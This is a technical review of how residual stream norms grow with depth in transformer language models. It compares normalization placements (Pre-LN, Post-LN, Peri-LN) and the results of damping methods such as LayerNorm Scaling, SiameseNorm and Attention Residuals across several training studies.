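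A plot of the derivatives in LLaMA2-7B can understate the influence of deeper layers, though it appears to support the theory most directly. The matrices look more and more diagonal with depth, but the plot averages over tokens, so entries that are positive for some tokens and negative for others cancel out. Small entries can also add up. In a model of width 4,096, suppose every entry of F · N′ is random with a typical size of 0.01. These entries would be almost invisible next to a diagonal of ones, yet a random change in the stream would cause a change in the layer's write 64% as long, since 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64.

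Another result complicates the claim that Pre-LN is the cause. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles both images and text, deeper language layers are less important, as usual, but the image encoder's layers stay about equally important even though the encoder also uses Pre-LN. Sun and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of the difference to future work. They also caution that tasks with long inputs or specialised subjects might depend on deep layers more than MMLU does.

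LayerNorm Scaling, a proposed remedy, shrinks the normalized inputs of deeper layers, but *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it did not improve models' use of depth on any of three measures.

### Depth and variance in controlled training runs

The models in these comparisons differ in many ways besides depth. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained Pre-LN models with 12 to 32 layers, kept the width fixed, and tuned the learning rate for each depth. The deeper models had higher variance at the last layer, and their layers' derivatives were closer to the identity.

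To find out which layers mattered, they replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if the loss rose by more than 10%. The next table gives perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Layers | Parameters | Perplexity | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 13.72 | 12 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13.65 | 13 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 13.53 | 15 |
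| 32 | 2.3 billion | 13.47 | 18 |

As models get deeper, the fraction of layers that are effective falls, but the number of effective layers rises and the model keeps improving. Muhtar and colleagues report that the fraction falls from 0.75 to 0.53, but their layer counts imply a fall from 1.00 to 0.56. The fraction clearly declines, but the size of the decline is uncertain.

The test is also demanding. For a model with a perplexity of 13.47, a 10% higher loss means a perplexity of about 17.5, so linearizing a layer could raise the perplexity to 17 and the layer would still count as ineffective. A fixed threshold will also tend to lower the fraction of layers that count as effective in deeper models, because if the same work is spread over more layers, each one does less. A layer that makes a large but nearly linear change would fail the test despite being essential.

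A second measure, the causal score, has a similar problem. It is based on the skipping test of Csordás and colleagues, with the effects averaged over pairs of layers and divided by the square root of the number of layers. Going from 12 to 32 layers therefore cuts the score by 39% even if the average effect of skipping a layer stays the same.

A comparison at a fixed size of 1.2 billion parameters gives better evidence of waste. Going from 16 to 32 layers, with a narrower model to keep the size fixed, lowered average accuracy on two benchmarks by half a point, and the fraction of effective layers fell from 0.75 to 0.53. At this scale, the extra layers did not make up for the lost width.

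#### Lower variance without better use of layers

Muhtar and colleagues propose that sparsity, in a broad sense that includes near-zero weights and unused connections, keeps the variance down and makes layers more effective. They tested this partly by varying the strength of weight decay in a 1.2-billion-parameter model:

| Weight decay | Perplexity | Causal score | Fraction of effective layers |
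|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.63 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 15.20 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 14.83 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 15.55 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 3.0 | 773.42 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

Stronger decay lowered the variance at every step. Layer use improved up to a decay of 0.1 and then got worse, so low variance does not guarantee effective layers. Muhtar and colleagues attribute the reversal to excessive damping. A simpler reading is that decay shrinks all the layers' writes together, which lowers the variance without changing any layer's relative contribution. On this reading, the improvement up to 0.1 comes from better training in general.

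Other changes both lowered the variance and raised the scores. The models appear to have 16 layers, so each step of about 0.06 in the fraction of effective layers is one layer crossing the threshold.

- Training on sequences of 2,048 tokens instead of 256 raised the fraction from 0.69 to 0.81. At 8,192 tokens it fell back to 0.75, although the variance kept falling.
- Letting all attention heads share one set of keys and values halved the variance and raised the fraction from 0.81 to 0.87.
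- Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs, had three to six times less variance than ordinary models with the same number of active parameters. In the larger pair, the fraction rose from 0.81 to 0.94.

The mixture-of-experts result is the largest but is hard to interpret. The larger of these models has 7 billion parameters in total, compared with about 1 billion in the ordinary one, so greater capacity could explain both the better perplexity and the more nonlinear layers.

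The theory also does not connect sparsity to the growth in a Pre-LN model. The theorem covers a residual network without normalization, in which each write is proportional to the stream by construction. Muhtar and colleagues describe it as an abstract proxy and list the missing normalization among its limitations. In the experiments, lower variance and more effective layers often occur together, but the weight-decay runs show that one can occur without the other.

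Depth itself can harm performance in much deeper networks. In models of up to 512 layers, Srivastava and Kanan found that Pre-LN stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each method and depth, they reported that three other designs still broke down but did not list Pre-LN among them, so its decline at 512 layers may be partly due to the learning rate.

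### Small writes as useful refinement

Late layers might also make small changes because the prediction needs only small adjustments by then. By the middle of the network, the stream may already encode a few likely next tokens, and the remaining layers can lower the loss by adjusting their probabilities. Figliolia and Millidge accept that such refinement may be useful but doubt that it fully explains the small changes. Their main evidence is that many deep layers can be skipped with little harm, although they take as much compute to run as early ones.

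This result is compatible with the finding that late layers matter for the current prediction, because the tests measure different things. An MMLU score changes only if the model picks a different answer. If skipping a layer lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.6, the score usually stays the same, but the loss on that token rises by 0.29. Training minimizes this loss, so a layer can be useful for the training objective while adding almost nothing to the MMLU score. Csordás and colleagues make a similar distinction, and consider it wasteful for a model to use half its layers to match probabilities.

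In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative contributions of the last layers rise again, even though the residual stream norm there is among the largest in the network. This is evidence that growth is not the only cause of the small relative contributions just after the middle. Training can evidently produce large writes in the last layers when they lower the loss, so the small writes just after the middle are unlikely to reflect a hard limit. Weight decay could still help keep them small, since it discourages large writes. In the last layers, large writes may lower the loss enough to outweigh this penalty.

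Csordás and colleagues found further evidence for refinement by changing the training objective. They trained standard transformers with 244 million parameters on arithmetic problems, to predict either the whole text or only the answers. The models trained to predict only the answers used more of their layers when working them out. Questions are largely unpredictable, so a model that has to predict them may devote its late layers to getting the probabilities right. Normalization was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. But they judged the difference by eye from four examples, so the evidence is only suggestive.

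They also compared two independently trained Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, by fitting a linear map from every layer of the smaller model to every layer of the larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seems to do the same computation in smaller steps, so each layer makes a smaller relative contribution. The average depth of the influential layers stayed about the same as problems got harder, in tests on multi-step questions and mathematics problems with 20 examples for each level of difficulty.

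Refinement and growth can also reinforce each other. If late layers need to make only small changes, training creates little pressure to lengthen their writes, and a long stream makes each write's effect smaller by default. Both explanations predict small relative contributions late in the network, so measurements on trained models can't easily separate them. They predict different results if the growth is removed during training. If growth was limiting the late layers' influence, those layers should contribute more and the loss should fall. If they were already making the changes the model needed, training should shrink their writes to match the shorter stream, and the loss should barely change.

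## How the placement of normalization changes the growth

Nearly all the growth curves described so far come from Pre-LN models. Other designs normalize the residual stream itself, or normalize each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. Comparing these designs with Pre-LN shows how much of the growth depends on where normalization is placed.

### Three update rules

With x as the stream and f as a sublayer, the three designs are:

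| Design | Update | Norm after the sublayer | Effect of doubling the sublayer's output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | x ← Norm(x + f(x)) | fixed, apart from the gains | the write turns the stream more, but the norm hardly changes |
| Pre-LN | x ← x + f(Norm(x)) | depends on the size and direction of the write | the write doubles and stays in the stream |
| Peri-LN | x ← x + Norm(f(Norm(x))) | rises by at most the norm of the normalized write | none |

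In Post-LN, the sublayer takes the residual stream as input without rescaling it first, and normalization then rescales the sum of the stream and the sublayer's output. The other two designs don't normalize this sum, but Peri-LN uses a second normalization to set the length of each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. The last column ignores offsets.

The third design takes its name from *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The paper's version also normalizes the embedding before the first layer and the stream after the last layer.

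### Why a Post-LN norm curve means something else

Without gains, each normalization in a Post-LN model gives every token's vector a norm of √d, where d is the width, so the norm stays constant with depth regardless of the sublayers' outputs. With gains, the norm depends on the gains and on which coordinates are large. If every gain is 2 at one layer and 1 at the next, the norm is 2√d after the first and √d after the second, although nothing has accumulated or been removed.

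A Post-LN model could have a different norm curve and still make the same predictions. Suppose we double all the gains of one normalization, halve the matrices that read from the stream in the next sublayer, and double the matrix and offset that produce its output. The stream and the sublayer's write both double, so their sum doubles too, and the next normalization removes the factor of two. The norm at that one point has doubled, but the model computes the same function. In a Pre-LN model, the corresponding change has to rescale the embedding and all the writes together, which leaves every growth rate unchanged. We can therefore learn about the relative size of the writes from the shape of a Pre-LN curve, but not from that of a Post-LN curve.

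A better measure for Post-LN is the norm of the sum before normalization, divided by the norm of the stream before the addition. If a write is orthogonal to the stream and 30% as long, this ratio is 1.044. Normalization then divides the sum by this ratio, which shrinks the old content by 4.2%. After 48 such sublayers, the original vector makes up 13% of the stream's length. This is the same share as in a Pre-LN stream that grows by 4.4% at each sublayer, but the Post-LN model's writes don't have to grow.

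Keeping the norm fixed can make token vectors too similar in deep networks. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses untrained models in which attention roughly averages the vectors at earlier positions, so each attention write makes the tokens more alike. In Post-LN, this effect is equally strong at every layer. In Pre-LN, its strength falls roughly in proportion to one over the depth, because the writes stay the same size while the squared norm of the stream grows. This growth therefore helps keep the tokens distinct, at least in untrained networks. A deep Post-LN model starts training with token vectors that are much more similar than those in Pre-LN, and they may be nearly identical, a failure called rank collapse.

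Growth can also reappear inside a Post-LN layer during training. In the 48-layer models that Wang, Han and colleagues saw collapse, the sum before normalization became longer. The normalization divides by this length, so it also shrinks the gradients passing backward through it. If every sum were 10% longer than a normalized vector, the 96 normalizations in a 48-layer model would reduce the gradient along the direct path to about a ten-thousandth of its size. Gradients through the sublayers could make up for this, but did not do so in the collapsing models.

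### How fast a Peri-LN stream can grow

In a Peri-LN model with all output gains at 1 and no offsets, every write has a norm of √d, or an rms of 1. If the writes are uncorrelated with the stream, each adds 1 to the variance, so the variance grows linearly with depth. Kim and colleagues make this estimate and describe the growth as linear or sub-exponential.

The upper limits that Kan and colleagues derived do not need the assumption about correlation. For a model with D layers, n tokens and width d, their linear limit on the average absolute value of the final coordinates is

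‖X₀‖/√(nd) + 2D(γ_max + β_max)

where ‖X₀‖ is the norm of all the embeddings joined together, γ_max is the largest output gain in any layer and β_max is the largest output offset. The factor of 2 is there because each layer has two sublayers. The quadratic limit on the variance is approximately the square of this expression. They prove a similar quadratic limit for the variance of a single coordinate across different inputs.

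In a 24-layer model with unit gains, no offsets and embeddings of rms 1, the average absolute value is at most 49 and the variance is at most about 2,400. If the writes are uncorrelated, the estimated variance is 49. This is consistent with the upper limit, which is reached when every write points exactly along the stream.

These limits hold for any weights, as long as the gains and offsets have a common limit across layers. Unlike the exponential bound for Pre-LN, they don't require weight decay. But nothing in the architecture limits the gains. Multiplying the embedding, the output gains and the output offsets by ten leaves a Peri-LN model's predictions unchanged, just as multiplying the embedding and all the writes by ten does in Pre-LN. Kan and colleagues describe Pre-LN streams as unbounded and Peri-LN streams as bounded, but this contrast assumes that the output gains are fixed while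 the Pre-LN weights can vary freely.

### The Peri-LN study

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-style models with all three placements, at 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters (excluding embeddings). The two smaller sizes had 24 layers and the largest had 32. They used 30 billion training tokens per model and repeated each run with five random seeds. They tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.005. Pre-LN did best at 0.002, which they also made the default for Peri-LN. Post-LN needed much lower rates.

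They measured the stream's variance at each layer on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Before training, the variance of the Pre-LN stream rose roughly linearly with depth. During training, the growth with depth became exponential and the variance reached very large values. The Post-LN variance stayed roughly constant, as the update rule requires, and the Peri-LN variance grew much more moderately than the Pre-LN. The same pattern appeared at all three sizes.

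This is the most direct evidence that exponential growth comes from training rather than from the Pre-LN design alone. But the results are plotted without fitted rates, and the study does not describe separating ordinary tokens from those with massive activations, which can dominate an average variance. *SiameseNorm* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) also reports near-exponential growth, in the norm of a 1.3-billion-parameter Pre-LN model.

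The next table gives the average loss on web text:

| Parameters | Post-LN | Pre-LN | Peri-LN | Pre-LN runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 7.46 | 3.43 | 3.34 | 2 of 5 |
| 1.5 billion | 5.38 | 3.29 | 3.18 | 0 of 5 |
| 3.2 billion | 4.43 | 3.20 | 3.11 | 3 of 5 |

No Peri-LN run diverged. Peri-LN also had the best average over five benchmarks at every size, but much of its lead at 3.2 billion parameters comes from one poor Pre-LN run. The averages exclude diverged runs, which leaves only two Pre-LN runs at that size. They averaged 57.9 and 55.5, while the five Peri-LN runs ranged from 58.3 to 58.8. A Pre-LN run that goes well therefore comes close to Peri-LN, and the clearest advantage of Peri-LN in this study is its reliability.

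#### The test with the output gain fixed at 1

Peri-LN adds both a normalization and a new set of gains. To separate their effects, Kim and colleagues trained models with 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, fixing the output gains at 1 and leaving the embedding unnormalized. These models still had a lower loss and fewer gradient spikes than Pre-LN models. Learned gains lowered the loss slightly further, so most of the benefit came from normalizing the writes.

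Fixed gains also limit how much late layers can change the stream's direction, because the sublayer outputs stay the same length while the stream grows. When the gains were fixed in the 400-million-parameter model, the angles between layers changed in the deeper layers. Kim and colleagues describe this as a falling contribution of the main path, but if the sublayer outputs have constant length, the relative contribution of the sublayers must fall instead. With learned gains, the model can counteract this by lengthening the outputs of later sublayers.

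#### Their explanation for the stability

Kim and colleagues explain the stability by comparing gradients for the output matrix of the last MLP. In Pre-LN, the gradient grows in proportion to the MLP's hidden activations, so very large activations produce very large gradients. In Peri-LN, the output normalization divides the gradient by the norm of the MLP's output, which grows along with the hidden activations and so roughly cancels their effect on the gradient.

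The proof computes the prediction directly from the Pre-LN stream, whereas real Pre-LN models normalize the stream first. This final normalization divides the gradient by the rms of the stream, so a write large enough to dominate the stream also reduces its own gradient. In that case, the difference between the designs is smaller than the proof implies. Output normalization still has an advantage because it acts on each write separately, whether or not that write dominates the stream.

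### Later comparisons of Pre-LN and Peri-LN

Three later groups compared the designs under different training settings. The table shows their results for the larger models alongside those of the 2025 study.

| Study | Parameters | Measure | Pre-LN | Peri-LN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1.5 billion | loss (lower is better) | 3.29 | 3.18 |
| Kan and colleagues | 1.5 billion | loss (lower is better) | 2.88 | 2.89 |
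| Li and colleagues | 1.3 billion | perplexity (lower is better) | 10.84 | 10.84 |
| Srivastava and Kanan | 1.3 billion | average accuracy on eight tasks | 48.0% | 51.6% |

Li and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens at three learning rates. The two designs had the same perplexity at the two higher rates, and Pre-LN did slightly better at the lowest. By contrast, the loss gap of 0.11 that Kim and colleagues found means that Pre-LN's perplexity was about 12% higher. Li and colleagues mark runs that had loss spikes, and they mark none of their Pre-LN runs.

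Kan and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with settings tuned for Pre-LN. In the smallest model, one of five Pre-LN runs diverged with weight decay and three of five diverged without it. No Peri-LN run diverged. In the larger models, the Pre-LN runs trained normally and had a loss about 0.01 lower than the Peri-LN runs.

The exception is Srivastava and Kanan, who found a clear advantage for Peri-LN with about as many tokens as Li and colleagues used. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design at smaller sizes and extrapolated it to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained their main models without weight decay, which may have worsened Pre-LN's results, since Pre-LN was less stable without it in Kan and colleagues' experiment.

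These results suggest that Peri-LN mostly protects against failed or damaged runs. When Pre-LN trains smoothly, slowing the growth gives little or no gain. This is some evidence that growth itself does not severely limit Pre-LN models of this size, although output normalization also changes things other than the growth rate.

Peri-LN did not keep its advantage in very deep, narrow models. In Srivastava and Kanan's depth experiment, its loss got worse beyond 96 layers, well before Pre-LN's did, even with the learning rate tuned at each depth. Slower norm growth is evidently not enough to make extra layers useful.

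Post-LN did poorly in most of these experiments. In Li and colleagues' tests, it had a higher perplexity than Pre-LN at the lowest learning rate (12.61 compared with 11.21) and diverged at the middle one. In Srivastava and Kanan's tests, it failed to converge properly at 1.3 billion parameters. But shallow models can train well with it. In the nine-layer models of Ren and colleagues, Pre-LN and Post-LN reached nearly the same loss (2.7603 and 2.7607) when all layers trained together. When the layers were added in phases, Post-LN's loss was 0.033 lower.

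#### Normalizing the embedding

The size of the embedding relative to the writes also matters. Kim and colleagues found that normalizing the embedding slightly lowered the loss of Peri-LN models, especially small ones. In a Pre-LN model, Li and colleagues found that it raised the initial norm from about 2 to about 45 and flattened the growth in the early layers, but it also raised perplexity by 0.4.

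A likely reason is that the writes start at different sizes. In Peri-LN, each write begins training with the same norm as the normalized embedding, so it can substantially change the stream's direction. In Pre-LN, the early writes may have norms much smaller than 45, which would let them easily change the direction of a stream of norm 2 but have little effect on one of norm 45. The steep growth in the first layers of a Pre-LN model may therefore occur partly because the embedding is small and the first writes quickly outweigh it.

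### Placements in released models

GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3 and the first Gemma models use Pre-LN. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) classes Gemma 2, 3 and 4 as Peri-LN. In a comparison of open model designs, Raschka also notes that Gemma 3 places RMSNorm at more points around its sublayers than Qwen3 does.

OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes the output of each sublayer but not its input:

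x ← x + Norm(f(x))

It also normalizes the queries and keys inside attention. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 keeps this arrangement, and calls it post-normalization. The name is easy to confuse with the original Post-LN, which normalizes the sum after the addition. OLMo normalizes each sublayer's output before the addition, so its residual stream can grow. The limits that Kan and colleagues derived for Peri-LN also apply to OLMo, since they depend only on the output normalization.

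Kim and colleagues count OLMo 2 as a Peri-LN model, on the grounds that normalizing queries and keys plays much the same role as normalizing the input. In their tests the two versions performed similarly, with full Peri-LN slightly ahead at the two smaller sizes. But Pre-LN and full Peri-LN models normalize the input to each sublayer, so the length of the stream doesn't affect the sublayer's output. In OLMo 2, the MLP receives the stream at its actual length, and because the MLP is nonlinear, a longer stream can change the direction of its output as well as its size. Attention also averages values of different lengths, so tokens with long streams count for more.

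Open models differ in where they place normalization. Qwen3.5 uses Pre-LN, which Ren and colleagues still described as the standard choice in 2026, while Gemma 4 uses Peri-LN.

### How learned gains bring growth back

The output gains set the length of each write in a Peri-LN model. If the gains increase with depth, the writes do too, and the stream's norm need not grow linearly. The gains only need to grow at the same rate as the norm to keep each write at a fixed fraction of it, and the norm then grows exponentially again. A gain that starts at 1 and rises by 4.5% per layer would reach about 7 after 45 layers.

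In the models that Kim and colleagues trained, the output gains started near 1 and became more spread out with depth. Srivastava and Kanan found that the gains rise with depth in two released models, Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B.

The clearest case is Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers and a width of 4,608. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, gives the model's residual stream norm at several layers, numbered from 0. The last two columns are calculated from those norms.

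| Layer | Norm | Rms | Average growth per layer since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 940 | 14 | – |
| 12 | 3,300 | 49 | 11.0% |
| 31 | 19,400 | 286 | 9.8% |
| 45 | 42,900 | 632 | 5.8% |

Over the whole range, the norm grows by a factor of about 46, or 8.9% per layer, which is about twice the rate of GPT-2 XL, a Pre-LN model. The percentage rate falls with depth, so the growth isn't strictly exponential, but it is far from linear, since the norm rises by about 200 per layer at first and about 1,700 at the end. The first token probably does not inflate these figures, because Hollowell's main extraction averages the activations from the 50th token onward.

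Unit gains could not have produced this curve. The 90 writes after layer 0 would each have an rms of 1, so even if they all pointed along the stream, its rms could reach only 104, not 632. The writes in the last 14 layers must have an average rms of at least 12, and that minimum assumes they all point along the stream. If they were instead equal in size and orthogonal to the stream, each would need an rms of about 107.

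Gemma 2 27B stays within the limits that Kan and colleagues derived, but only because its gains make those limits very loose. Peri-LN prevents a sublayer from lengthening its write through its weight matrices, but training can still lengthen the write through the gains.

This makes it harder to attribute the growth to Pre-LN. A model that can set the size of every write directly, with one learned number per coordinate, still ended up with much larger writes in its later layers. That fits the explanation that later layers need larger writes to affect a stream whose norm is already large. It also fits an earlier result from Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who found that weight decay on output gains raised the loss of Gemma models. However, this is one model, and we can't tell from its norm curve alone whether the larger gains were useful.

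Measurements on other Gemma models suggest that the residual stream grows in many directions. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* tracks the stream's smallest singular value, which measures its size in its weakest direction. From the embedding to the output, this value rises by a factor of between 10 and 632 in the Gemma 1, 2 and 3 models tested, and by a factor of 612 in Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers. In Gemma 4, it falls at some layer to between 0.5% and 3.2% of its starting value. Gemma 2, 3 and 4 all use Peri-LN, so the placement of normalization cannot explain why Gemma 4 differs from Gemma 2 and 3.

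## Experiments that damp, remove or enlarge the growth

Several groups have trained models with designs that damp, remove or enlarge the growth. If growth keeps deep layers from contributing, reducing it should lower the loss and increasing it should raise the loss. None of the groups changed only the growth, so each result also depends on the design's other effects.

### Damping: LayerNorm Scaling

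Sun, Song and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling as a remedy for the curse of depth. It divides each sublayer's normalized input by the square root of the layer number l, counted from 1:

x ← x + f(Norm(x)/√l)

Layer 1 gets its usual input, and layer 16 gets a quarter of it. They reported better pre-training results than with ordinary Pre-LN.

With fixed weights, this rule lowers the variance but also shrinks the deep layers' relative contributions. Suppose a stream starts with norm 1 and each of 24 layers adds an orthogonal write of norm 1. The variance rises 25-fold, and the last write is 20% as long as the stream it joins. If the write from layer l is instead divided by √l, the variance rises only 4.8-fold, but the last write is just 9% as long as the stream. In a Llama-style MLP the write can shrink even more, because the output can vary with the square of the input. So if LayerNorm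 Scaling makes deep layers more useful, it must do so by changing training.

A model can also cancel the factor during training by learning larger normalization gains in deeper layers. Srivastava and Kanan found that the learned gains largely cancel it.

They also provide the best independent evidence that LayerNorm Scaling helps. They followed the original set-up, training Llama-style models on C4, a collection of web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. At 1.3 billion parameters, LayerNorm Scaling averaged 50.9% on eight tasks, compared with 48.0% for Pre-LN. At 6.7 billion parameters, with a shared learning rate and 11.7 billion training tokens, its loss was 2.464, compared with 2.545 for Pre-LN. In a separate set of 1.3-billion-parameter runs, its final variance was about 29% of Pre-LN's, so its norm was a little over half as large.

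#### The December 2025 test

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reported a less favourable result with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 200 and 400 billion tokens of educational text, mathematics and code. The reasoning primitives in the table are short synthetic tasks, such as tracking the values of variables.

| Measure | Pre-LN, 360M | LayerNorm Scaling, 360M | Pre-LN, 1.7B | LayerNorm Scaling, 1.7B |
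|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.18 | 2.16 | 1.96 | 1.97 |
| Mathematics word problems | 3.7% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 11.0% |
| Reasoning primitives | 30.1% | 31.4% | 34.8% | 44.4% |

The paper describes the gains as minor and says they diminish in the larger model. The loss results fit that description, but the gain on the reasoning primitives rose from 1 point to almost 10. After further training on mathematical text, the larger model was still about 8 points ahead on the primitives and about 5 points behind on the word problems.

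All three measures of depth use were worse with LayerNorm Scaling than in the baseline, at both model sizes. LayerNorm Scaling lowered the depth score, which estimates how deep in the network the layers that influence later tokens are. The other two measures used predictions read from intermediate layers, with a small trained adapter at each layer. With LayerNorm Scaling, these predictions resembled the final ones earlier in the network, and their accuracy on a reasoning task peaked earlier. The late layers therefore did less than in the baseline, as the calculation for fixed weights would suggest.

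Growing the model during training, which the same study also tested, did increase its use of depth. These models started with a few layers and gained four more at a time, each new group copied from layers in the middle of the network. At 1.7 billion parameters, the better of two versions matched the baseline's loss and solved 18.6% of the word problems. Its accuracy on the reasoning task kept improving up to the last layer, whereas the baseline reached its final accuracy by layer 18. The grown models use ordinary Pre-LN, so their use of depth improved without any added restraint on the norm.

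The two groups' findings on loss may differ because of the data, the optimizer settings or the amount of training. Srivastava and Kanan used 80 tokens per parameter in their main runs and no weight decay or gradient clipping (a common limit on the size of each update). The 1.7-billion-parameter models were trained on about 235 tokens per parameter. If LayerNorm Scaling mainly helps early in training or prevents instability, long and stable runs would show less benefit.

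#### A bounded replacement for normalization

Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, damp the inputs without using the layer number. They replace normalization with

γ ⊙ tanh(λx/(κs))

where s is the standard deviation of the stream and λ and κ are constants. The function tanh is nearly linear for small inputs and never exceeds 1 in absolute value. They choose κ so that nearly all coordinates stay in a chosen range. The block's input then has a standard deviation of about λ/κ before the gain, whatever the size of the stream.

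They prove that, for suitable constants, the final variance is smaller than with LayerNorm Scaling. They report slower growth and strong benchmark results in Llama-style models with 374 million and 1 billion parameters. But the method shrinks the inputs of all layers by the same factor, so it reduces growth partly by making every write smaller relative to the embedding. It also estimates the variance before each MLP instead of calculating it exactly, which made training about 1.6% faster. Neither change isolates the effect of the stream's size.

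### Flattening the curve by raising its start

Li and colleagues increased the norm of the embeddings in a Pre-LN model. This flattened the early part of the norm curve but raised perplexity by 0.4, which corresponds to a loss increase of about 0.036.

This is evidence that a flatter curve is not better in itself. But the longer embeddings also weakened the effect of the first layers' writes, and the normalization, which had no learned gain, removed any learned differences in length between tokens. Either change may have contributed to the worse result.

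Their own design, SiameseNorm, keeps the growing stream and adds a second one whose norm is fixed. Both streams, x and y, start as the token's embedding. Each sublayer reads their sum and adds its output o to both:

o = f(Norm(x + Norm(y)))

x ← Norm(x + o/√l)

y ← y + o

The stream y is an ordinary Pre-LN stream, in which gradients can pass back along an unnormalized path. In x, each normalization slightly shrinks the older content, so recent outputs can keep their influence even when y is large.

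At three learning rates, SiameseNorm reached perplexities of 10.57, 10.43 and 10.48, compared with 11.21, 10.84 and 10.89 for Pre-LN. After 350 billion tokens at the highest rate, SiameseNorm reached 9.42 and Pre-LN 9.67. The added normalizations increased the parameters and computation by less than 0.1%. Perplexity improved even though y grew, but SiameseNorm also gives each sublayer a second, differently weighted sum of the earlier outputs, which could help even if the growth were harmless.

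### Separating direction from scale

Figliolia and Millidge tried to make each layer's influence independent of the stream's norm. Their norm-agnostic network stores the stream as a direction vector u, with fixed norm √d, and a separate scale ρ. Each sublayer goes through four steps:

1. It computes an output from u and subtracts the output's mean.
2. It removes the part of the output that is parallel to u.
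3. It rescales what remains to norm √d and multiplies it by a · m. The number a is learned for each layer, and m lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token.
4. It adds the result to u, and the network records any change in length in ρ.

The product a · m sets how far the write turns the stream. If it is 0.3, the turn is about 17 degrees at every depth and for every token, whether ρ is 1 or 1,000. The factor m rises when u lies along one of a few directions that the layer has learned to respond to.

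The scale ρ can still grow. Orthogonal writes with a · m = 0.3 would each multiply it by 1.044, almost exactly GPT-2 XL's rate per layer. Unlike in GPT-2 XL, later writes automatically grow in proportion to ρ. In the experiments, norms in the ordinary models were up to 120 times as large as in the norm-agnostic ones.

Figliolia and Millidge report a lower training loss than with ordinary transformers, with the largest advantage in the deepest models. The layers' contributions were also more even across depth, and attention sinks and extreme weights were less pronounced. One would expect these results if growth had been limiting the deep layers.

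However, the design combines several changes. Orthogonal writes put none of their length into the part that normalization removes. Rescaling the output protects against very large activations, much as Peri-LN does. Figliolia and Millidge found that subtracting the mean improved numerical stability and benchmark results. The multiplier m lets each token receive more from some layers than from others, which an ordinary transformer can do only through its weights.

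The unstable first version multiplied each layer's output by the current norm of the residual stream but did not make the output orthogonal to the stream. So making layers independent of the norm was not enough for stability, and the later version succeeded at least partly because of the other changes.

The network can also skip a layer when it estimates from the current direction that the layer's write would be small. Models that skipped about 20–25% of their layers matched a full-depth baseline with the same training compute by using the compute they saved to train on more tokens. Some layers therefore contribute little for some tokens even when the norm no longer limits their effect, although the extra training tokens may have made up for some loss.

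### Replacing the running sum

*Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026), from the makers of the Kimi language models, removes the fixed sum altogether. Each sublayer computes its own weighted average of the embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs:

h = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ

Here v₀ is the embedding, the other v's are the earlier outputs, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. The weight of vᵢ is proportional to

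exp(q · Norm(vᵢ))

where q is a learned vector that belongs to the sublayer doing the reading. The normalization keeps an output from getting a high weight just because it is long. Since h is an average, its norm can't exceed that of the longest vector in it. It can still grow with depth if later outputs are longer, but it does not grow merely because more outputs have accumulated.

If every q is zero, all the weights are equal, and with 20 vectors h is exactly one twentieth of the ordinary Pre-LN stream. The normalization at the start of the next sublayer removes that factor, so the sublayer receives the same input as in Pre-LN and produces the same output. The network therefore computes the same function as a Pre-LN network, although the norm of h no longer accumulates. Any advantage in the forward pass must come from unequal weights, which let a layer emphasize or ignore particular earlier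 outputs.

Storing every output takes a lot of memory in large training runs, so the Kimi Team designed a block version. It sums the outputs within each block of layers as usual and takes the weighted average only over these sums. Using about eight blocks kept most of the benefit. In their scaling experiments, this version matched the loss of a baseline trained with 1.25 times as much compute. They then trained a 48-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They report that its output magnitudes stayed bounded with depth, its gradients were more even, and it did better than the baseline on every benchmark they tested.

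A second team found a smaller benefit. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the block version lowered the loss by about 0.017 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters and raised accuracy on English grade-school mathematics problems by 4.9 points.

#### A reimplementation with mixed results

Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) found in *Delta Attention Residuals* that Attention Residuals failed in larger models. The table gives perplexities from their experiments, including those for their own alternative, Delta Block.

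| Parameters | Pre-LN | Their version of Attention Residuals | Delta Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 billion | 38.71 | 37.39 | 37.08 |
| 0.53 billion | 32.00 | 31.75 | 31.16 |
| 1.04 billion | 29.70 | 31.76 | 29.19 |
| 7.57 billion | 17.43 | 18.58 | 16.00 |

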